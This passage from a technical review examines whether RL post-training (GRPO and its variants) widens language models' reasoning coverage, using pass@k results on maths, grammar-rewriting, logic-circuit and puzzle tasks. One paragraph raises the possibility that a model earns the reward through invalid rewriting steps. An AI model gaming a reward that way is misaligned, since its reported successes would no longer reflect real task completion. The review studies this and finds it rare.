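Yuan and colleagues built a method on this argument, Bayesian Boundary Gating, which weights each problem by how much a rise in its success rate p should improve pass@k. They start from a uniform prior over p, update it on the number of correct rollouts m, and average the derivative of pass@k, k(1 − p)^(k−1), over the posterior. With eight rollouts and k = 16, the relative weights are 67% for m = 0, 23% for m = 1, 7% for m = 2 and 2% for m = 3. Problems with four or more correct rollouts get no update.

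The method builds on a weighted policy gradient from Zhu and colleagues, which reduces the reward for right answers but keeps the full penalty for wrong ones. The table compares the method with the weighted gradient alone and with two simpler changes, giving pass@1 and then pass@256.

| Training | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.5% / 96.2% | 28.5% / 78.5% | 24.4% / 80.9% | 7.4% / 53.3% |
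| Weighted gradient, 20 epochs | 76.5% / 94.4% | 38.5% / 73.7% | 38.9% / 77.9% | 9.7% / 53.3% |
| Stopped after 5 epochs | 74.0% / 96.6% | 36.3% / 77.4% | 36.0% / 79.4% | 9.1% / 53.3% |
| Leaving out problems with 6 or more right | 73.6% / 96.0% | 37.9% / 77.2% | 35.0% / 80.8% | 9.7% / 53.3% |
| Bayesian Boundary Gating | 75.6% / 96.6% | 37.1% / 78.5% | 37.1% / 81.1% | 9.9% / 63.3% |

Gating kept the base model's pass@256 on every test but hardly widened coverage. The score was unchanged on OlympiadBench and rose by less than one problem on Minerva, and the ten-point gain on AIME amounts to three problems. Stopping training early avoided much of the loss without a new method. Each row in the table comes from one training run, and the paper's main comparison gives the 20-epoch weighted gradient 74.6% on OlympiadBench, compared with 73.7% in the table, so gaps of about a point mean little.

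The method scores one or two points lower on pass@1 than the weighted gradient on three of the tests. It saves computation on updates but not on rollouts, since the model has to attempt a problem before the algorithm can leave it out. Yuan and colleagues used one training set and 7B models, and leave open whether the results extend to larger models or more varied data.

### Protecting prompts that the base model rarely solves

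*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) treats zero-success prompts in nearly the opposite way. Zhou notes that the tilt cannot explain a fall in coverage and attributes the fall to the small number of rollouts. In Zhou's account, training on other prompts changes the shared parameters, and the model stops giving a rare right answer before that answer can appear in a rollout and earn a reward.

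Zhou's method, Per-Problem Base Anchoring, samples eight answers to each training prompt from the frozen base model. Prompts with at least one right answer get ordinary GRPO training. The rest get no reward update, only a KL penalty for moving away from the base model. This protected about 70% of prompts. The extra sampling adds only about 1% to the number of rollouts.

Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B on Omni-MATH with three random seeds. On average, anchoring raised pass@1 from GRPO's 25.1% to 29.0% and pass@256 from 68.3% to 73.0%. The base model's pass@256 was 69.1%. The table shows single runs, including two controls.

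| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 25.0% | 68.4% |
| GRPO stopped at step 300 of 1,000 | 25.0% | 70.2% |
| GRPO without the protected prompts | 26.7% | 70.5% |
| Base anchoring | 28.8% | 73.2% |

These results seem to conflict with the overtraining account. When Zhou dropped the protected prompts, GRPO trained only on prompts that the base model had solved at least once in eight attempts. According to Yuan and colleagues, training on such prompts can add almost nothing to coverage, yet pass@256 ended slightly above the base model's. Training on solved prompts may therefore both help and harm performance on unsolved ones through shared parameters. The two studies used different data and algorithms, and Zhou's control was a single run, so this is not decisive evidence against the overtraining account.

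It is also unclear how the anchor works. Zhou estimates the penalty by averaging log π − log π0 over the tokens of current rollouts, then adds it to the loss. Shah and colleagues showed that this estimator, called K1, has an average gradient of zero on fresh rollouts when used in the loss. If the code differentiates the formula as written, the anchor adds mostly noise, and something else must explain why it works better than dropping the same prompts.

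To locate the losses, Zhou examined prompts that the base model solves less than 10% of the time but has more than a 40% chance of solving at least once in 256 attempts. GRPO lost an average of 654 of these prompts, and anchoring lost 91. However, Zhou's totals for all prompts are smaller, at 201 and 73. The figures are inconsistent unless the totals cover a different set of prompts, so the benchmark scores are safer evidence. Zhou claims only that anchoring preserves coverage, and on prompts outside the base model's reach, anchoring produced no more right answers than GRPO.

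### Reweighting rare successes

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* gives rare successes more influence and easy prompts less, without removing solved prompts or protecting unsolved ones. In large groups, a prompt with a 99% success rate gets a weight of about 10 under GRPO and about 1 under the new method. The paper conjectures that GRPO's extra weight on easy prompts contributes to the loss of coverage. This weight cannot be the only cause, because Yuan and colleagues' plain policy gradient, which does not divide by the standard deviation, also lost coverage.

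The largest experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base for 1,000 steps on about 50,000 mathematics prompts. The new method had higher pass@k than both the base model and GRPO in seven of the eight model and test combinations. With a perfect checker to select correct answers, it needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO for similar coverage.

It also held up better under repeated training. After up to 50 epochs on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, a 360-million-parameter model scored as follows.

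| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 29.3% | 48.8% |
| PKPO, which optimises pass@16 directly | 30.7% | 75.9% |
| Maximum likelihood method | 33.2% | 83.4% |

Another experiment suggests that coverage can collapse even without many passes through the data. A small model trained on a million different mazes, seeing each just over twice on average. After GRPO training, its pass@k was barely higher than its pass@1, so further attempts at a maze it had failed rarely helped. The maximum likelihood method kept pass@k substantially higher than pass@1, and with 16 rollouts per maze it outperformed GRPO with 128.

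The method still needs at least one correct rollout, and it applies only to rewards of 0 or 1. The largest language model it was tested on has 4 billion parameters.

It also doesn't bring the mix of right answers closer to the tilt. With exact gradients on a single prompt, it changes only the speed of training, as unpenalised GRPO does, so the odds in the three-answer problem would still be about 2,940 to 1 at 99% accuracy. The same is true of Bayesian Boundary Gating, whose weights depend only on how many rollouts succeeded.

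## Constructed tasks that the base model almost never solves

Reweighting helps only after a correct rollout has turned up. But a model can also learn to give an answer that it has never sampled, because training on one prompt changes its output on others. Suppose it gives answer y′ to an easy prompt x′, and the answer receives an advantage A. A gradient step with learning rate η changes the parameters by η·A·∇log π(y′|x′). To first order, the log-probability of an answer y to a different prompt x then changes by

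η·A·[∇log π(y|x) · ∇log π(y′|x′)]

The bracket is the inner product of two gradients, and it is large when both answers depend on the same parameters in a similar way. It would be zero in a model with separate parameters for every prompt, which is the case the tilt formula describes.

Suppose a hard problem takes ten steps, and the model gets each step right 10% of the time. It solves the problem once in 10 billion attempts, but it solves a two-step problem once in 100. If training on two-step problems raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model will solve the ten-step problem about 35% of the time, even though no rollout ever contained a solution to it. This is an increase by a factor of about 3.5 billion. At β = 0.1, a tilt calculated for that prompt alone could raise the probability by a factor of at most 22,026.

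Progress can also come in stages. Once each step succeeds half the time, the model solves a five-step problem about once in 32 attempts. About 40% of groups of 16 attempts then contain a correct answer, so five-step problems become useful for training. All of this requires the problems to share steps. In the simulation by Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, the prompts had little in common, so learning on other prompts barely helped with the hard ones.

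With ordinary mathematics problems, nobody outside the developer knows which similar problems a base model saw in pretraining, so several groups have constructed tasks where they control what the model knows beforehand.

### A rewriting puzzle with a length limit

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, pretrained a small transformer from scratch on a made-up grammar. It has 20 letters, each of which can expand into one to three strings, and no two letters share a string. In their example grammar, a expands to qs, q to nd and s to iq. A contraction reverses an expansion, so the word ndiq reduces to a in three steps:

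ndiq → qiq → qs → a

The pretraining data were random chains of single expansions and contractions with no goal. The researchers then trained the model with GRPO to contract a word to the letter that had produced it. The reward was 1 for a correctly formatted chain that ended in the right letter, whether or not the steps in between followed the grammar.

The difficulty came from limiting the model's answer to 256 tokens. At level 1, the shortest solution made of single contractions fits. At level 2 it is one contraction too long, at level 3 two, and so on up to level 5. The training problems were 60% level 1, 20% level 2 and 20% level 3, so anything the model learned about levels 4 and 5 had to come from problems at levels 1 to 3. The table shows how many of 16 test problems at each level the pretrained model solved.

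| Attempts per problem | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | All 80 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11.25% |
| 256 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 13.75% |
| 1,024 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 17.5% |

The base model failed all 32,768 attempts at levels 4 and 5, so the 95% upper limit on its average success rate across the two levels is about one in 11,000. Abdulsalam and colleagues report that after GRPO training, the model reliably solved problems at both levels within 16 attempts. They present the success rates as curves averaged over three runs.

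The sampling rule may account for part of the contrast. In these experiments the model sampled only from its five most likely tokens at each position. If the researchers tested the pretrained model in the same way, no number of attempts could have produced an answer that needed a token ranked below the top five. Training can still reach answers that initially had zero probability under this sampling rule, because updates from other rollouts change shared parameters and can lift such a token into the top five.

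### From single steps to shortcuts

The researchers know the grammar, so a program can check every step the model writes. Besides single contractions, the program found two kinds of valid shortcut. A macro contraction, such as nds → a, combines successive steps and skips the intermediate word, in this case qs. A parallel contraction, such as ndiq → qs, carries out independent steps at once. Both save tokens, and neither appears as a step in the pretraining data.

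Early in training, successful answers consisted mostly of single contractions. Macro contractions began to increase at around iteration 5,000 and overtook single ones by about iteration 12,500, and parallel contractions became common later. By the end, most uses of a macro repeated one that the model had already used at an earlier checkpoint. This suggests that the model reached levels 4 and 5, where the words are longer and need several shortcuts, by reusing shortcuts that had earned rewards at level 2. A level 2 problem needs only one shortcut, and the pretrained model already solved three of 16 such problems within 1,024 attempts.

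The model could also have learned to earn the reward through invalid steps. According to the paper's main text, the model is given only the word, but according to an appendix, it is also given the target letter. If it is given the letter, a single invalid step from the word to the letter would earn the full reward. This is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the check on each step showed that invalid steps stayed rare under GRPO while valid shortcuts became more common.

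Invalid steps were much more common under rejection fine-tuning, which samples answers from the model, keeps the correct ones and trains the model to imitate them. On the same prompts it improved faster than GRPO at first, then levelled off, and GRPO's lead was largest at the hardest levels. Imitation copies everything in an accepted answer, including a faulty step that did no harm. GRPO also learns from the failures. For a group of G rollouts with n correct, let k₊ be the number of correct rollouts that contain some kind of step and k₋ the number of wrong ones that do. GRPO then encourages the step in proportion to

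k₊/n − k₋/(G − n)

Suppose two of four rollouts are correct, and an invalid step occurs in one correct rollout and both wrong ones. The expression is 1/2 − 1 = −1/2, so GRPO discourages the step, while rejection fine-tuning imitates it because it appears in a correct rollout. Abdulsalam and colleagues also show that with unlimited samples and very small updates, the two methods move the model in the same direction. The difference therefore comes from finite groups and repeated updates rather than from a different objective.

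The results also depended on pretraining. When the pretraining data contained fewer contractions, GRPO never reliably produced shortcuts. A control dataset with as many contractions as a successful one, but fewer in direct succession, did about as badly as the dataset with few contractions. Abdulsalam and colleagues conclude that the model must have seen sustained reductions before GRPO can compress them. Seeing longer reductions probably also raised the starting success rate, and a model with more early successes would discover shortcuts sooner for that reason alone.

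### Logic circuits in a pretrained model

In the grammar, each shortcut is a fixed string that the model could memorise. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, which had to simplify logic circuits within 128 tokens. They gave the logic gates meaningless names and changed the variable names in every problem. Supervised training taught the model what each gate does and how to eliminate one gate at a time, but did not teach it any of the shortcuts that the researchers later analysed. GRPO then rewarded correct final answers.

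Before GRPO, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits whose step-by-step solution fitted within the limit, but even with 1,024 attempts it rarely solved those whose solution was too long to fit. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 at the four harder levels, with 16 attempts per circuit. Each solution used a valid shortcut, and every step was correct. The next table lists the shortcuts. X and Y stand for any expression, and the last column counts the test circuits to which each shortcut applied.

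| Shortcut | Needed during GRPO training | Applied correctly |
|---|---|---|
| X XOR (Y XOR Y) → X | yes | 20 of 20 |
| X AND (Y XOR NOT Y) → X | yes | 22 of 22 |
| X OR (Y XOR Y) → X | no | 7 of 9 |
| (X AND Y) OR X → X | no | 0 of 11 |

The model had therefore learned operations rather than strings, and it extended them to a third shortcut that training never required. All three shortcuts replace part of the expression with a constant and then remove the constant. The model never used the fourth, which works differently. Training transferred to a similar shortcut but not to a new kind of simplification, although this rests on only two untrained cases.

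### Puzzles that need partial credit

In both of these experiments, some of the training problems were easy enough for the model to solve. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when none of them are. Its benchmark, DELTA, includes puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build a factory that sorts robots. Each robot carries a strip of coloured tape. One kind of machine removes the first colour from the tape and routes the robot according to that colour, and another adds a colour to the end. The researchers invented a text notation for these factories and wrote new puzzles, so the solutions could not have been in any model's pretraining data.

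The main experiment used a family called HAS, in which the factory must accept a robot if its tape contains a given sequence, such as blue, red, red, red. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Those 12,800 failures imply an average success rate of at most about 0.02%. GRPO with a pass/fail reward made no progress, as expected when nearly every group contains only failures.

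Sun and colleagues then rewarded each program with the share of test cases it passed, which gives the model far more to learn from. At a success rate of one in 10,000, a pass/fail result carries about 0.0015 bits of information per rollout, while a score out of ten tests can carry up to 3.5 bits. But progress stopped after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test. One likely reason is that a program can earn partial credit without a working search. For example, a factory that rejects every robot passes all the tests in which the sequence is absent.

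The researchers then switched the model trained on partial credit back to the pass/fail reward. Its success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly, and the final model solved all 100 test puzzles. Partial credit changed the course of training but not its target, because both rewards give their highest score to the same programs.

Sun and colleagues call the abrupt rise grokking, a term for networks that memorise their training data and only much later begin to generalise. Ordinary GRPO dynamics can produce the same shape without a sudden discovery. For a prompt with one right and one wrong answer, large groups and no penalty, the success rate p follows

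dp/dt = 2·(p(1 − p))^(3/2)

The success rate takes 90 units of time to rise from 0.01% to 1%, but only 20 to rise from 1% to 99%. Each step of the Manufactoria run used 768 rollouts, so even at a success rate of 0.1%, about half of the steps would have contained a correct program. The long plateau could therefore have been slow growth, too small to see on a chart that runs from 0 to 100%. The final model also solved 100 puzzles it had never trained on, which is more informative.

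As an alternative to partial credit, Sun and colleagues trained the model on three simple puzzle families, then on one of two intermediate ones, and then on HAS. The model mastered HAS almost completely when the intermediate family was REGEX, where the factory must recognise repeating patterns. Training on COMPR, where the factory must read the colours as a binary number and compare it with a threshold, did not have this effect, although the two families are about equally hard. This fits the account of shared parameters, since recognising a pattern and finding a sequence call for similar machinery.

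The recipe also failed on a harder family, PREPEND, in which the factory must add colours to the front of the tape. The machines can add only to the end, so a solution has to cycle the existing tape past the new colours. Partial credit rose modestly and then levelled off, and no program passed all the tests at any point in training.

### Learning to combine skills

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a separate paper from the overtraining study, tests whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it learned separately. The researchers used 25 functions that transform text, such as removing the vowels or rotating the letters. They gave the functions meaningless names and taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct what each one does. The model then had to predict the results of nested functions from the names alone. They trained it on combinations of some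 of the functions and tested it on combinations of the others.

Reinforcement learning on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% for two nested functions and near zero for three or more. Reinforcement learning on nested pairs also raised accuracy on deeper nesting that the model had not been trained on, from 5% to about 30% for three functions and from 1% to 15% for four. Rejection fine-tuning on the same pairs reached only 15% on pairs and never exceeded 2.6% on three functions.

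The held-out test is slightly easier than it sounds, because at least three pairs of the 25 functions do the same thing under different names. If the random split put one function of such a pair in training and the other in the test, the model had already trained on an equivalent combination. This overlap cannot explain the improvement at greater depth.

Yuan and colleagues also found that, with five nested functions, the trained model's lead over the starting model grew from 4 percentage points at one attempt to about 25 at 1,024. They take this as clear evidence of a new skill, but the gap can also widen when training only makes rare successes more common. If training raises a success rate from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the gap is 0.09 points at one attempt and 54 points at 1,000, yet at 100,000 attempts both models succeed almost every time. The result still shows that the starting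 model's success rates on these problems were very low and that training raised them considerably.

Yuan and colleagues also tested whether the gains transferred to Countdown, a task in which a model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. They taught a model the basic skills for both Countdown and the text functions, then used reinforcement learning on the text functions alone. Training on nested functions raised its accuracy on Countdown problems with three numbers from about 17% to 35%, while training on single functions raised it to only about 20%. A model that trained on nested functions but never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely. No Countdown answer earned a reward during reinforcement learning, so the improvement must have come through the shared parameters.

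In other experiments too, practising skills one at a time was usually not enough. *OMEGA* (2025), an earlier mathematics benchmark by Sun and several of the same colleagues, trained models on isolated skills. The models often scored above 69% on those skills but almost always failed on problems that needed two of them together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks carries over to the individual skills, but that practice on individual skills may not be enough for the combined tasks.

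DELTA contains an exception in another part of the benchmark, where the model writes programs that predict the path of a bouncing object, with complications such as gravity or a rotating container. Qwen3-4B-Instruct trained on 6,000 easy problems with one complication each. It could already solve some of them, so the training used only a pass/fail reward. It then solved 60–70% of problems with unseen combinations of complications, up from almost none. Sun and colleagues suggest that programs are easier to combine because the model can merge two pieces of code without inventing a new line of reasoning.

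Transfer to other kinds of change was more limited. Success was 70–85% on new problems at the training difficulty, 50–75% one level up, 15–50% two levels up, and in single digits on hard problems. It stayed near zero for starting conditions that make the object repeat the same path forever. A correct general simulator should handle those cases too, so the trained programs were probably accurate only for the kinds of motion in the training problems.

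Ma and Anand (2026) are more sceptical in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*. Their models write programs that transform grids, using 119 basic operations. After supervised training on single operations only, GRPO produced no solutions to two-operation problems. When the supervised examples included two-operation programs that no single operation could replace, the 8B model solved 18.3% of two-operation problems within 64 attempts. With two-operation examples that a single operation could replace, such as two mirror reflections that amount to one rotation, the rate was at most 0.6%. GRPO raised the 18.3% by 2.1 points, but it added nothing at 256 or more attempts and did not help with programs of three or four operations.

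Differences in how often the models succeeded before reinforcement learning may explain part of the conflict with Yuan and colleagues' results. Their Llama model could already solve some pairs of functions, so groups of 16 often contained a right answer. Ma and Anand's models, after training on single operations, solved at most about 2% of two-operation problems in 64 attempts, so nearly every group would have contained only wrong answers. This does not explain why GRPO failed to extend the models that had seen two-operation programs to greater depth, since Yuan and colleagues did observe that kind of extension with text functions.

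### Worked solutions from a teacher

A developer can also supply some solutions to problems that the model never solves. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, sorted mathematics problems by the number of attempts a model needed to solve them, up to 256. They took ten problems that needed more than 32 attempts and ten that the model did not solve at all, and trained the model on a stronger model's worked solutions to these 20. They then ran ordinary GRPO on a range of problems chosen to be hard but still solvable for the model. They re-sorted the problems with the improved model and repeated the process, for three rounds in all.

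The experiments tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, while GRPO without the teacher or the sorting lowered it by 0.5 points. In 538 cases across the five models, the starting model failed all 256 attempts at a problem. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these and failed every attempt in 38 cases where the starting model had succeeded at least once, a difference that sampling luck cannot explain.

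Unreadable answers might explain some of this result. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 17.7% on MATH500 in a single attempt, compared with 49.8% in Karan and Du's tests. On AIME 2025, three of the five starting models solved 10% to 20% of the problems in 256 attempts, although guessing whole numbers at random would solve about 23%. Many responses must have contained no usable answer, perhaps because they ran out of space or used the wrong format. Twenty worked solutions can teach a model to finish and box its answer, as well as to reason. The problem counts are also rough. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Cai and colleagues count 86 unsolved problems before training, but the model's test scores imply 53.

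The comparison also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the teacher's solutions alone. It includes the starting model, plain GRPO and the full curriculum, but no model that received those solutions without reinforcement learning.

### What the base model and the designers supplied

The evidence mostly supports the sceptical view that training in these experiments rearranged parts of the solution that the base model already had. This is a more useful claim than saying that the base model already had the whole solution, which is always true in one sense because a softmax model gives every answer some probability. Shortcuts in the grammar are made of contractions from pretraining, and Countdown improved only when the model already had the basic skills. One of the failed Manufactoria answers that Sun and colleagues print already describes the right plan, a machine that tracks how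 much of the sequence it has seen. But its program omits the required names for its machines and stops at the first wrong colour, whereas the trained model's program returns to an earlier state and continues searching.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, provide direct evidence for the sceptic. They trained three versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to solve arithmetic puzzles, one by working forwards, one by working backwards, and one with a random mixture of the two. Each method suits one of two problem types. All three versions started at about 80% accuracy. After GRPO on longer problems, the model trained on both methods used the right one for each problem and exceeded 95%. The forward-only and backward-only models did not discover the other method and levelled off at about 60% and 50%.

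However, Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained for only 500 to 1,000 steps, and a run that short is weak evidence that a method would never emerge. In the grammar experiment, macro contractions began to spread only at around iteration 5,000, though the steps are not directly comparable because the models and batches differ. The grammar's length limit also made the old method useless on the harder problems, whereas in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' experiment a model that works forwards can still solve some problems that would be easier to solve backwards.

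The sceptic also points out that graded rewards and curricula bring in outside information, though the amount varies widely. Partial credit in Manufactoria uses the same tests as the pass/fail reward and only gives their results in more detail. A curriculum adds a person's judgement about which problems are related, and the failure with COMPR shows how much that judgement can matter. A teacher's worked solutions supply the reasoning itself.

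| Result | Help beyond a pass/fail reward on the hard problems | Outcome without it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting levels 4 and 5 | easier problems; chained contractions in pretraining | few shortcuts without the chains |
| Longer circuits | supervised lessons on single gates | not tested |
| Manufactoria HAS | partial credit, or related easier puzzles | no progress |
| Combined ball simulations | practice on each complication separately | almost none solved |
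| Three or more nested functions | lessons on each function; practice on pairs | near zero without the pairs |
| Mathematics curriculum | a teacher's worked solutions; sorting by difficulty | pass@256 slightly below the starting model |

Only the mathematics result depends on someone else's solutions to the kind of problem being tested. In the other five, the model found the solutions during reinforcement learning, but it combined skills learned in earlier training and got its first rewards from easier problems or partial credit.

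Even with this help, the tilt does not fully explain the results. Levels 4 and 5 of the grammar contributed no rewards, and neither did Countdown in the text-function experiment. A formula that treats each prompt separately would leave the model's answers on those tasks unchanged, but they changed greatly. If a safety argument calculates a bound for each training prompt from the base model and the reward, those bounds therefore do not limit how far training can move the model on other prompts.
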